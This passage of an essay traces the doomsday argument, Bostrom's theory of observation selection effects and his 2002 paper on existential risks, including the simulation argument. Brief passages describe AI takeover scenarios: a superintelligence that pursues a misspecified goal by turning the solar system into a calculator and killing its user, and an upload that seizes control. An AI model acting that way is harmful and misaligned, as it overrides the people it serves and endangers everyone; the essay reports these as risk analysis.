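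Olum thinks it very strange that our estimate of our own prospects should depend on whether there are aliens in regions of space that can never affect us. *Anthropic Bias* includes a version of this complaint in its chapter of invalid objections. A sensible reply is that the aliens would change what we can infer from our position without changing anything that happens here. But this dependence still seriously limits the doomsday argument's use as a forecast, since nobody knows whether the aliens exist.

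### Against the self-indication assumption

Outsiders weaken the doomsday shift because they are real people one might have turned out to be. The self-indication assumption has the same effect without requiring aliens, because it counts merely possible people in much the same way. Bostrom saw the appeal of this and considered two arguments for the assumption and two against it.

One argument for the self-indication assumption involves a bookmaker who stands outside God's coin toss. The bookmaker knows everything that the created people know, so both sides should agree on fair odds. They seem to disagree if the created people reject the assumption, because the bookmaker will have ten customers after heads and only one after tails. Bostrom replies that the bookmaker must also take account of being the bookmaker. One person in eleven is the bookmaker after heads and one in two after tails, so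 the bookmaker should favour tails by 11 to 2. There are ten times as many bets to settle after heads, so the fair odds are 20 to 11 in favour of heads. The created people reach the same odds, because they make up ten elevenths of the population after heads and half of it after tails. Both sides therefore agree without the assumption, and the bookmaker's position gives no reason to accept it.

The other argument is that more people will be right if everyone adopts it. If everybody guesses heads, either ten people are right or one is wrong. Bostrom answers that the number of other people who would be right is no evidence about the coin. He imagines a king who will spread true beliefs among his subjects if you expect his first child to be a boy, and false ones if you expect a girl. That might be a good reason to want to expect a boy, but it does not make a boy more likely.

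The first argument against the self-indication assumption was one of Leslie's favourites. The assumption makes larger populations more probable in proportion to their size. So if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers, someone who does not know their birth rank should be certain that it does, even if they know that the process creating observers was extremely unlikely to create infinitely many. Bostrom was still pressing this point in August 1998, against the economist Robin Hanson on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. He considered it a very serious problem but not a refutation, partly because infinite quantities cause trouble throughout probability theory.

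The second argument came from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He argued that a coincidence requires two independent things that happen to go together. If you have forgotten your birth rank and then learn that it is very low, there is a coincidence between you and that rank. Your being alive is not such a coincidence, because you could not have asked the question otherwise. If somebody wrote descriptions of all possible people on slips of paper, drew one at random and found that the person described existed, that would be a reason to think that many people exist, but nobody has made such a draw. Bostrom found the argument persuasive but admitted that it was too loose to settle the matter.

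He also warned against applying only half of the reasoning. Someone who treats their own existence as evidence for a large population, but ignores their low birth rank, will be far too optimistic. He compared this to stopping halfway across a road and getting run over by a bus, when either pavement would have been safe.

### What remained in 1997

Without the self-indication assumption, Bostrom could see no way of avoiding some kind of doomsday shift. But he could not say how large it should be, or even exactly what it would be a shift towards, because both depend on the reference class. He lists five candidates:

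- people who actually think about the doomsday argument
- people who could understand it
- people who have some idea of their place in human history
- people who are self-aware
- people who are conscious.

If the reference class contains only people who think about the doomsday argument, our early position in it might mean only that people will soon lose interest in the argument. Bostrom also suggests counting episodes of a person's life instead of whole people, so that someone who spends a long life thinking about the argument counts for more than someone who spends an afternoon on it. This suggestion later became the basis of his theory.

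Leslie, following a suggestion by Carter, even allowed a reference class of all humans born in one's own week or later. He thought the tiny prior probability of the human race ending within that week would prevent any absurd forecast. Bostrom points out that the size of the probability shift varies with the class chosen while the prior stays the same, so one prior cannot correct for every class.

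Bostrom ends the *Investigations* with a plea for more work on the reference class. Because beliefs about human survival are at stake, he writes, "it should be a priority to try to resolve these perplexities". This is some evidence that the doomsday argument gave him a reason to study extinction, though at this point he wanted to study a problem in probability theory. The acknowledgements are better evidence that the argument brought people together. In them he thanks Leslie, Parfit and Hanson, as well as Wei Dai, Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg, several of whom appear later in this history.

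### A defence in Mind

In 1998 the computer scientists Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver published "A Refutation of the Doomsday Argument" in the philosophy journal *Mind*. Bostrom replied in the same journal the following year with "The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking", rejecting all five objections he found in their paper.

The first objection is that the argument has a poor record. Suppose each member of a population that ends after a thousand births predicts that the total will be at most twice their own birth rank. Then 501 of them will be right and 499 wrong, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Bostrom replies that we should expect a narrow margin, because this is the boldest prediction a believer would make at even odds. If each member instead predicts at most three times their rank, 667 will be right, and if each predicts at most thirty times their rank, 967 will be right.

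Korb and Oliver also apply the argument to a single life. A reader who has known about the doomsday argument for one minute should apparently expect not to know about it for much longer, and so to die before finishing the article. Bostrom's simplest answer is that a healthy reader's prior probability of dying in the next half-hour is extremely low, and would still be low after a considerable upward shift. He also thinks there should be no shift at all, because moments in other people's lives are outsiders that cancel it, just as alien civilisations would cancel the shift for humanity.

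Korb and Oliver also object that a single birth rank is too small a sample to matter, but a single ball was enough in the two-urn example. They say, too, that one can push the predicted end of humanity as far into the future as one likes by considering larger and larger possible totals of humans, all treated as equally likely. Bostrom answers that the same reasoning would have reassured anyone worried about nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Even in Korb and Oliver's own example, with totals of up to 2,048 billion, the doomsday argument reduces the expected number of humans by more than two-fifths.

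The last objection is that our genes fix our place in history, so nobody is a random sample of humanity. Bostrom borrows his reply from Leslie. Suppose an experiment creates three people of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex in another. A woman in the experiment who doesn't know which group is female should bet that it is the larger one, even though her genes made her a woman. If everyone bets that their own sex is the larger group, five thousand people win and three lose.

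In the paper, Bostrom defends the doomsday argument without endorsing its conclusion. He writes that further work is needed to find out what, "if anything", is wrong with the reasoning, and that the problem of the reference class is "still unsolved". Many critics were attacking a much stronger claim than his. He insists that someone who accepts the argument need only think that the risk of doom is higher than they had believed, not that doom is likely soon.

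### Why not give up self-sampling?

In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) argues that science cannot do without the self-sampling assumption. Rejecting it would have been the obvious way for him to escape the doomsday argument, since he had already rejected the self-indication assumption.

According to many cosmological theories, the universe is infinite, or at least so large that even very improbable things happen somewhere. For example, a black hole emits particles at random, and there is a minute chance that they will form a human brain with the experience of reading a particular thermometer. With enough black holes, every possible human observation will occur. According to one theory, the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and according to another it is 3.1. Astronomers have measured 2.7. But on both theories it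 is practically certain that somebody somewhere gets a reading of 2.7, so the mere fact that somebody got that reading favours neither theory.

The measurement becomes evidence again if we use the fact that *we* got this reading and treat ourselves as a random sample of observers. Almost all astronomers who measure the temperature will get our result if the true value is 2.7 K, but only a tiny minority of deluded or very oddly placed observers will if it is 3.1 K. This self-sampling assumption explains why we should prefer the 2.7 K theory, and Bostrom concludes that we need the assumption or something like it.

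Yet the same assumption has stranger results than the doomsday argument. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom 2001) collects several of them. In one, Adam and Eve know that a pregnancy would lead to billions of descendants. Under the assumption, they can be almost certain that sex will not result in a pregnancy, because otherwise they would be the first two of billions. Olum gives a version in which a nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of exploding, and we make a firm plan to colonise space if and only if it does. If colonisation would multiply the number of humans a thousandfold, the usual calculation reduces the probability of an explosion from 90 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The result is the same if the star has already exploded or failed to explode, but the light has not yet reached us.

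Olum calls it ridiculous to think that we could influence a star in this way. Bostrom argued that the self-sampling assumption does not imply any such power, but he agreed that what it does imply is hard to believe. Leslie was willing to accept those implications. Bostrom wanted a rule that would keep the result about the radiation and drop the ones about Adam and the star.

### Observer-moments

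Bostrom (2000) offers such a rule in his doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*. According to the abstract, it is a modified self-sampling assumption that "does not lead to the Doomsday argument" but still meets the needs of science. Routledge published a revised version of the thesis in 2002 as *Anthropic Bias*, in a series of outstanding dissertations edited by the philosopher Robert Nozick.

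*Anthropic Bias* starts from ordinary selection effects. If a net cannot catch fish shorter than six inches, a catch of large fish does not show that the pond has no small ones. Observation selection effects work the same way. We know that intelligent life evolved on Earth, but this is no evidence that it evolves easily, because every observer comes from a planet where it did. Questioning aliens by telepathy wouldn't help, since they would all report that life had evolved on their planets too.

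Bostrom introduces the new rule in the book's tenth chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*. People can be uncertain about what time it is as well as about who they are, so he divides each observer's life into brief stretches, which he calls observer-moments. The strong self-sampling assumption says that one should reason as if one's present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. For example, a man with severe amnesia spends two hours in one room and then an hour in another. If he knows this but cannot tell which room he is in, he should at every moment think it two-thirds likely that he is in the first. The result is the same whether observer-moments last five seconds or five minutes, as long as they are all the same length.

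This refinement matters because a person who learns something moves from one observer-moment to another, and the two do not have to belong to the same reference class.

### The observation equation

Bostrom puts the theory into a formula, the observation equation:

P_α(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ [ P_α(w_σ) ÷ |Ω_σ ∩ Ω(w_σ)| ], summed over every σ in Ω_h ∩ Ω_e

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | the observer-moment that is doing the reasoning |
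| h and e | the hypothesis and the evidence |
| P_α(h \| e) | the probability that α should give to h in the light of e |
| σ | any possible observer-moment included in the sum |
| w_σ | the possible world in which σ exists |
| P_α(w_σ) | the prior probability that α gives to that world |
| Ω_h and Ω_e | all the possible observer-moments of which h is true, and all those of which e is true |
| Ω_σ | the reference class of σ |
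| Ω(w_σ) | all the observer-moments in the world of σ |
| γ | the same sum taken over the whole of Ω_e, which makes the probabilities add up to one |

The sign ∩ means the members that two sets share, bars around a set mean the number of its members, and Σ means "add up". The calculation starts with every possible observer-moment that has your evidence and for which the hypothesis is true. Each one gets the prior probability of its world, divided by the number of observer-moments in that world that belong to its reference class. The sum of these values is then divided by the total for all the observer-moments that have your evidence, whether or not the hypothesis is true for them.

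The equation works with any reference class, and Bostrom's main example shows how much the result depends on which one a person chooses. A machine tosses a fair coin in an empty world. If it lands heads, the machine creates one person with a black beard and one with a white beard, in separate rooms. If it lands tails, it creates only the person with the black beard. Everyone created knows these rules. They spend an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, when they can see their beards in a mirror. If each hour of a person's life counts as one observer-moment, there are four after heads and two after tails. Someone who sees a black beard must then judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

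| | All observer-moments in one reference class | Those who see a black beard in a class of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8 | 1/2 ÷ 1 = 1/2 |
| Tails | 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4 | 1/2 ÷ 1 = 1/2 |
| Probability of heads | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The black beard is evidence for the smaller population if the wide class is used, just as an early birth rank is in the doomsday argument, but it isn't evidence for either population if the narrow class is used.

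The same thing happens with totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans, which have prior probabilities of 5 and 95 per cent. Each person counts as one observer-moment, and the evidence is that one is among the first 200 billion. If everyone belongs to the same class, the sum for the small total is 0.05 × 200 billion ÷ 200 billion, or 0.05, and the sum for the large total is 0.95 × 200 billion ÷ 200 trillion, or 0.00095. The small total then has a probability of 98 per cent, as before. If the class contains only the first 200 billion people, the divisor is 200 billion in both sums. They come to 0.05 and 0.95, so the probability of the small total stays at 5 per cent.

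Bostrom separates the classes this way because people who are no longer uncertain about the question differ in a relevant way from those who still are. Someone who sees a white beard knows that the coin landed heads, and someone born after the first 200 billion people would know that the small total was wrong.

But there is an objection. In the dark, everybody should think that a black beard would make tails two-thirds likely, because the equation gives that result with either choice of class. When the light comes on and the beard is black, it seems that they should adopt that figure. Bostrom replies that the person has lost information as well as gained it. In the dark they knew "this is a moment at which I don't know the colour of my beard", but that is no longer true, and "this" now refers to a different moment. The later observer-moment therefore need not adopt the earlier figure.

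The reply shows that the narrow class is possible, which is all Bostrom claims. But using that class can lead a person to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. In the dark, they should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket that returns $100 if the coin landed tails, with the sale cancelled if their beard turns out to be white. With the light on and a black beard in the mirror, they should be willing to sell the ticket for $55. They then lose $5 however the coin landed. Bostrom can say that different observer-moments are entitled to different odds, but many people will find this at least as strange as the doomsday shift.

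### The exchange with Olum

Olum, a physicist, thought all this was unnecessary because the self-indication assumption was right. Olum also pointed to a sudden jump in the rival view. Suppose a coin toss creates ten billion people if it lands tails and some smaller number if it lands heads. According to Leslie and Bostrom, a person who has just been created should think heads 50 per cent likely whether heads would have created a billion people, a thousand or one. But if heads would have created nobody, the probability drops to zero. On the self-indication assumption, the probability falls smoothly towards zero as the number gets smaller.

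By then, Bostrom's main argument against the self-indication assumption was a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed their search to two theories that seem equally good. In the first, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and in the second, it contains a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the self-indication assumption already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely.

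Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the two theories were equally likely to begin with, but argues that they may not be. If a stranger promises you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you will probably refuse, and you will still refuse if the promise is ten million. This suggests that you trust such promises less as they get bigger. Maybe we should also trust theories less in proportion to the size of the universe they describe, which would cancel the philosopher's reason for favoring the larger universe.

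Bostrom and Ćirković replied in 2003 in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, had already concluded in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* that there was no compelling reason to accept the self-indication assumption. They say that scientists prefer theories with few independent assumptions, and do not object to theories that posit a lot of matter. Most cosmologists are happy to believe that the universe is infinite.

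Bostrom and Ćirković then change the story so that the two theories agree about the size of the universe and differ only in how densely observers populate it, again by a factor of a trillion. A penalty for size no longer helps. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against one thousand on the crowded universe, and loses. The experiment has only a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, but this does not outweigh odds of a trillion to one, so the philosopher makes the same bet again. Olum could respond by penalising theories for the number of observers instead of for size, but that would completely cancel the self-indication assumption and bring back the doomsday shift it was supposed to remove. Bostrom and Ćirković call this response "a blind alley".

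The philosopher Bradley Monton tried to rescue the preference for large populations in another way. The philosopher in the story seems presumptuous because nobody there knows their birth rank among all the observers in the universe, so no doomsday shift cancels that preference. In *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, Monton (2002) argues that a doomsday shift is possible even for people who don't know their rank. Bostrom and Ćirković disagreed, and Darren Bradley later defended Bostrom on this point in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*.

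The story is effective against Olum, since very few people would cancel an experiment on such grounds. It is less useful to Leslie, because a believer in the ordinary self-sampling assumption could tell astronomers just as presumptuously that a star will not explode. Bostrom and Ćirković agree, so they also consider the doomsday argument inconclusive. In their view, it depends on assumptions about one's place among observers that a reasonable person can, and arguably should, reject.

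### Who chooses the reference class?

All of this depends on choosing a suitable reference class, and the theory does not specify which one to choose. *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, a later essay, describes Bostrom's solution as choosing the class carefully enough to avoid the unwelcome results. A critic could object that if one picks the class because it removes the doomsday shift, the theory has not explained what is wrong with the doomsday argument.

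*Observation Selection Theory* sets some limits on the reference class. The class must sometimes include people who see something different from oneself. The tidiest class, containing only observer-moments indistinguishable from one's own, would remove the doomsday shift but make astronomy impossible. Everyone in it would have the same temperature reading, so the reading could not favour 2.7 degrees over 3.1. The class also cannot always include everybody if one rejects the strange conclusions about Adam and Eve. Bostrom adds that arbitrary differences should not determine who is included.

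Many reference classes still satisfy these conditions. Bostrom considers a further test, following the rule that would make the largest expected share of its users right. He sees that this is partly circular, because calculating the share requires probabilities that depend on the rule. He suspects that "there will remain a subjective factor in the choice of reference class" and does not find this embarrassing. Reasonable people can have different prior probabilities about ordinary matters, and he asks why they should not also differ about their place among observers.

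The comparison is fair up to a point. People who disagree about an ordinary prior can usually collect evidence that brings them closer together, but it is hard to see what observation could settle a disagreement about the reference class. How much this matters depends on the problem. According to the table of contents of *Anthropic Bias*, deluded observers place "only lax demands on the reference class", so cosmologists who choose different classes can still agree about the temperature of the radiation. The doomsday argument is more sensitive to the choice. Bostrom says explicitly that someone prepared to accept the consequences may go on using the class of all observers. Two people could then agree on the observation equation and on everything known about wars, plagues and technology, yet one could put the probability of the small total at 5 per cent and the other at 98.

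## Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks

While finishing *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom was also studying the dangers to humanity, which he had largely left out of his papers on probability. In April 2001 he presented a draft paper in Palo Alto at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology. He published the final version in 2002 as *Existential Risks*, in an online journal that had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Bostrom was a transhumanist, someone who hopes that people will use technology to become far more intelligent and long-lived. *Existential Risks* discusses many of the same topics as Leslie's book, but gives the doomsday argument only one paragraph.

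### Global and terminal risks

Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk is endurable if people can recover from the damage or find ways to cope with it, and terminal if they cannot.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

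Bostrom classifies existential risks as both global and terminal. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition includes the second outcome because he uses "terminal" to cover more than death. For an individual, he counts a life sentence in prison or permanent severe brain damage as terminal, because either can prevent a person from living the life they hoped for. He classifies a world war with conventional weapons as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover, but adds that this doesn't make such a war acceptable.

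Probability is a further dimension of risk, which Bostrom defines as the best estimate people can make at the time. The first atomic test therefore counts as an existential risk, because some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was impossible, but people had to decide based on what they knew then.

Bostrom gives several reasons for treating existential risks separately. Humanity can't learn by trial and error if it can't recover from the first error. Our institutions and instincts developed in response to disasters that left survivors. Protection benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it, so markets will probably supply too little. Future generations would also bear the loss, an idea that later writers developed into an argument about astronomical numbers of lives.

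### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divides existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper and by the title of a book on general relativity. The classes refer to a posthuman society, one whose members have used technology to gain much greater abilities and much longer lives.

| Class | What happens | Examples |
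|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Nuclear war, an engineered virus |
| Crunch | Humans survive but can never become posthuman | Exhausted resources, a world government that stops progress |
| Shriek | A posthuman society arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | One uploaded mind takes over |
| Whimper | A posthuman society gradually and irreversibly loses almost everything we value | Evolution favours beings who care only about competing |

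An upload is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. It could run faster than the original and improve its own design, and each version would be better than the last at designing the next. If this happened suddenly, one upload could become far more intelligent than everyone else and stop anyone from catching up, and the future would then depend on one person's preferences.

The evolutionary whimper could happen without anyone intending harm. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they could evolve very fast. Those who spent some of their resources on play or other unproductive "hobbies" would lose ground to those who spent everything on competing. The winners might not even be conscious. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but less generous societies would then outcompete it. Bostrom concludes that preventing this outcome may require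 a single decision-maker at the highest level, which he calls a singleton. It could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. This conclusion is in tension with his inclusion of an unshakeable world government among the possible causes of both crunches and shrieks.

Bostrom thinks crunches are much less likely than bangs, but gives shrieks a substantial probability. He admits that identifying a shriek requires deciding what is desirable. If a good future has to include many of the people alive today, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman society in eighty years would be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would be dead by then. He leaves that question open.

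### Leslie's list, revised

Bangs are the class closest to Leslie's subject. Bostrom ranks them roughly by how likely he thinks they are to cause extinction, though he offers the order only as a basis for discussion:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. a badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered disease
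6. an accident with nanotechnology
7. something unforeseen
8. a disaster caused by a physics experiment
9. a natural disease
10. an asteroid or comet
11. runaway global warming

Leslie had discussed most of these risks, and had included his own "something-we-know-not-what". Bostrom's order differs most from Leslie's on nanotechnology, since Leslie had thought that grey goo was two or three centuries away. Bostrom worries more about attackers than accidents. Careful engineers could make their machines depend on a rare chemical so that none could survive in the wild, but an attacker would leave out such precautions. He also expects a destructive self-copying machine to be easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, which would leave a dangerous period before the defence was ready.

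The simulation shutdown is new, and so is the kind of danger Bostrom sees in computers. Leslie had worried about computers breaking down and people deliberately letting machines replace us. Bostrom describes a machine that does exactly what its programmers told it to do, but they gave it the wrong goal. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He thinks a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human intelligence, a common theme in the media, is extremely unlikely.

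Bostrom's example of engineered disease is stronger than Leslie's rabbits, a few of which survived. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus did not affect humans, but the researchers published their method.

Bostrom removes or downgrades several of Leslie's dangers. He uses ozone loss as his standard example of a risk that humanity could endure. He considers supernovae, supervolcanoes, air pollution and a gradual loss of fertility too unlikely to cause a terminal disaster. He classifies hostile aliens as a "whimper", a danger for our distant descendants to deal with. Asteroids stay on the list, but near the bottom. A body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which is a chance of about 1 in 5,000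 per century, and it would probably take a larger one to kill everybody.

Bostrom cites Leslie's book in six places, only one of which concerns the doomsday argument. He uses it as a source for the world's stock of plutonium, about two thousand tons, or some ten times the amount still in warheads. He also cites it on the role of impacts in past mass extinctions and on the danger of nuclear war during the Cold War. He calls the book "excellent" and recommends its first two chapters for more detail on several of the bangs, and its fourth for the ethics of human extinction. Leslie's survey of dangers therefore contributed more visibly to the paper than his reasoning about birth ranks did. Bostrom also thanks Leslie for comments on the paper, along with Hanson, Olum and Ćirković. All four had written about the doomsday argument or the assumptions behind it, and they included both critics and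 defenders of the argument.

### From extinction to lost potential

Bostrom differs from Leslie most importantly in what he counts as a disaster. Leslie mainly asked whether there would still be people, while Bostrom asks whether intelligent life from Earth will achieve what it could. By his definition, a permanent end to technological progress would be an existential disaster even if billions of people lived contentedly for as long as the planet allowed. He says that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risks would be "nil", because failing to develop it would itself be an existential disaster. But the end of *Homo sapiens* might not be one if our posthuman descendants flourished.

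The definition therefore depends on a view of what is valuable. Someone who thinks ordinary human life is good enough has little reason to put permanent stagnation in the same category as everyone's death. The definition is good evidence for Beard and Torres's description of the first wave of existential-risk studies as transhumanist and techno-utopian.

The change also weakens the connection with the doomsday argument, which is about how many people there will be. A stagnant world of ten billion people who each lived a hundred years would have 100 million births a year, or 200 billion in two thousand years. If it lasted for millions of years, the total would be enormous even though humanity's potential had been lost. A flourishing posthuman society with few members and very long lives could add only a small number of people to the total. Even if the doomsday argument were sound, it would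 not directly measure existential risk as Bostrom defines it.

Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasts it with maximin, which is to choose the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction remains whatever we do. For example, a bubble of collapsing vacuum that started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago might be about to reach us. The worst case of every action therefore includes extinction, so under maximin we should do whatever would be best if we were about to die, which Bostrom says would mean we should all start partying. Maxipok avoids this result because it takes account of how likely the disaster is.

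Maxipok does not help anyone choose between two okay outcomes, and Bostrom accepts that there are other moral aims. But he thinks an existential catastrophe would be so great a loss that reducing the risk should dominate when we act for humanity as a whole. He recommends more research, complaining that scholars have written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. He also wants governments to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. He includes superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, arguing that we will have to face its dangers eventually and that it could help us build defences against nanotechnology.

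Bostrom thinks that in an extreme case, a country or coalition would have a duty to attack a state that refused to regulate dangerous nanotechnology. How well anyone can estimate the risks matters a great deal if a rule can justify war.

### Direct and indirect estimates

In the eighth section of the paper, Bostrom describes two ways of making such estimates. The direct method is to give each possible disaster a probability, add the probabilities, and subtract the total from one to get the chance of success. This is close to the calculation that Leslie declined to do. The total is right only if each figure is the chance that this disaster will be the one that ruins us, since otherwise some futures are counted twice. Bostrom lists questions that would help, such as whether superintelligence will arrive before advanced nanotechnology, but apart from his rankings he does not give the separate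 probabilities that the method needs.

The indirect method starts from general facts about our situation and needs fewer guesses about future technology. One such fact, known as the Fermi paradox, is that we have seen no sign of extraterrestrial life, although there are many planets where it might have begun. Bostrom infers that at least one step between an Earth-like planet and a civilisation visible across space must be extremely improbable. Hanson had named this obstacle the Great Filter. If we have not already passed it, it lies ahead of us, and perhaps nearly every civilisation destroys itself once it reaches a certain level of technology.

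The filter could well be in our past, for example at the origin of the first self-copying molecules or of complex cells. These steps took a long time, which suggests that they were difficult. Bostrom warns that slowness alone proves little. Oxygen breathing also evolved late, but only because oxygen took hundreds of millions of years to build up in the air. He concludes that, for now, the paradox doesn't tell us much about our prospects. That would change if we found life that had evolved independently on another planet. The discovery would be bad news, especially if the organisms were complex, because it would make an early filter less likely.

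Bostrom then discusses observation selection effects and the doomsday argument, which he calls "highly controversial". He says the argument may be sound in theory, but some conditions for applying it are not satisfied, so "applying it to our actual case would be a mistake". He does not name the conditions, but refers readers to his reply in *Mind* and to *Anthropic Bias*. The most likely candidate is the requirement that we belong to the same reference class as all the people who may live after us. His verdict is firmer than in *Anthropic Bias*, which leaves room for people who accept the argument.

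Psychological biases might also give us reason to revise our estimates. Bostrom suspects a "good-story bias", which makes a future seem more realistic if we have seen it in films. Few films end with everyone dying suddenly and for no interesting reason, so we may underestimate that possibility. There is also evidence that people overrate themselves. In one survey, 94 per cent of sociologists thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. But other studies suggest that the public estimates risks quite rationally, and Bostrom doubts that results about personal risks apply to existential ones.

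### The simulation argument

The remaining indirect argument, the simulation argument, is Bostrom's own. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) recalls trying a rough version on colleagues during coffee breaks for a couple of years, then finding the rigorous form one evening on his way to the gym at Yale. He describes it as one step away from his existing theory of observation selection effects and his work on future technology. The doomsday argument had led him to that theory, so it contributed indirectly to the simulation argument too.

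Bostrom argues that at least one of these statements is true:

- Humans are very likely to go extinct before reaching a posthuman stage.
- Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history.
- We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The reasoning assumes that a suitable computer program could be conscious, and it relies on estimates of the physical limits of computing, which suggest that a posthuman civilisation could simulate its ancestors in huge numbers. Suppose that only one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, and that only one in a hundred of those runs simulations, but that each of these runs a million. On average, there will be a hundred simulated histories for every real one. If all the histories contain about the same number of people, 100 out of every 101 people with experiences like ours are simulated. A result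 like this follows unless one of the two fractions is extremely small, as it would be if the statement about extinction or the one about lack of interest were true.

The last step goes from what is true of most people to what you should believe about yourself. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, explains it with Bostrom's analogy of a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If you know that 60 per cent of people have it, and nothing else relevant, you should be 60 per cent confident that you have it. Likewise, if nearly everyone with experiences like yours is simulated, and nothing in your experience shows which group you are in, you should be nearly certain that you are simulated.

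One can accept the simulation argument without believing that we are simulated. Someone who is 70 per cent confident that either extinction or lack of interest prevents such simulations need only be about 30 per cent confident of being in one. In a 2009 article, *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom wrote that he believed we were probably not simulated. The FAQ gives the idea a "substantial probability" but no number.

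In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom calls the result pessimistic. Anyone who thinks we are probably not simulated has to give the other two statements a combined probability of more than about a half. They could give nearly all of it to lack of interest, so the argument doesn't set a minimum risk of extinction. But lack of interest would also be unwelcome. If a posthuman world contained many free individuals with great resources and human-like motives, some of them would presumably run simulations, so a world without such simulations probably has few such people.

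Bostrom thought the simulation argument was a more successful way to reason about our prospects than the doomsday argument, because it uses only "fairly uncontroversial parts" of the theory of observation selection effects. It compares people who cannot tell whether they are simulated. The doomsday argument also requires us to treat ourselves as a random sample from a class that includes people who know they were born much later and who may be very different from us. A person can exclude them from the reference class, which removes the doomsday shift, and still accept the simulation argument.

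Other philosophers disagree about which argument is better. Lewis (2013), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Simulation Argument*, agrees with Bostrom that the simulation argument succeeds and the doomsday argument fails. *Why Doomsday Arguments Are Better than Simulation Arguments* ranks doomsday arguments higher and holds that people who sympathise with doomsday reasoning have particular reason to resist Bostrom's conclusion.

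### Trusting physics but not your hands

Birch objects that the simulation argument depends on being sceptical about some things and not others. To estimate how many simulations there will be, we have to trust our evidence about the physical limits of computers. To apply the DNA analogy, we have to assume our evidence gives us no reason to think we have real human hands. But our evidence about our own hands seems at least as good as our evidence about the computers of the distant future. If we trust both kinds of evidence, we have good reason to think we are not simulated, and if we trust neither, we don't know how many simulations there are.

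On his website, *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom links this objection to one he answers in the FAQ. He replies that if we are in a simulation, the statement about living in one is true. If we are not, our evidence about computers is reliable and the original reasoning works. Either way, at least one of the three statements holds.

Birch had considered a reply of this kind and found that it proves too little. He changes the DNA example so that only people without the sequence are reliably told how common it is. If you are told that 60 per cent of people have it, that figure is correct if you don't have the sequence, but the true figure could be anything if you do. It is then no longer clear that you should be at least 60 per cent confident of having it. Our estimate of the number of simulations is likewise reliable only if we are not simulated. Real simulators might have computers too weak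 to create more than a few people, and might mislead those people about the laws of physics.

The reply therefore saves the list of three statements, but it doesn't settle how confident anyone should be of living in a simulation. That is a problem for Bostrom's use of the argument in *Existential Risks*, where he wants to push people who reject the simulation hypothesis towards the more pessimistic alternatives. They could instead say that most people like us are simulated but that they themselves are not. The philosopher Brian Weatherson argues in *Are You a Sim?* that this isn't irrational. The position is still uncomfortable, because if everyone with similar experiences took it, almost all of them would be wrong.

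### At least 25 per cent

After reviewing the indirect arguments, Bostrom gives his own opinion that "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided", referring to the total risk. He adds that the best estimate may be considerably higher, and that even a risk of about 1 per cent would deserve serious attention. His figure covers all four classes of disaster and has no time limit, so it is not directly comparable to Leslie's 30 per cent, which was for extinction within five centuries.

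Nothing in the paper suggests that the estimate includes a doomsday shift. Leslie gave one figure before applying the argument and another after. Bostrom gives only one, and he has already said that applying the argument would be a mistake. The arithmetic also makes a full shift very unlikely. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, an ordinary estimate of 25 per cent would rise to 99.7 per cent. To reach 25 per cent after such a shift, he would have had to start from about 1 in 3,000, which is hard to believe of someone who had just listed so many dangers he took seriously.

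Other reasoning about observers may have influenced Bostrom's figure of 25 per cent. He says that the indirect arguments together add "important constraints", but that he has no room for the details. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the figure comes from the simulation argument and how much from his views about nanotechnology, war and superintelligence.

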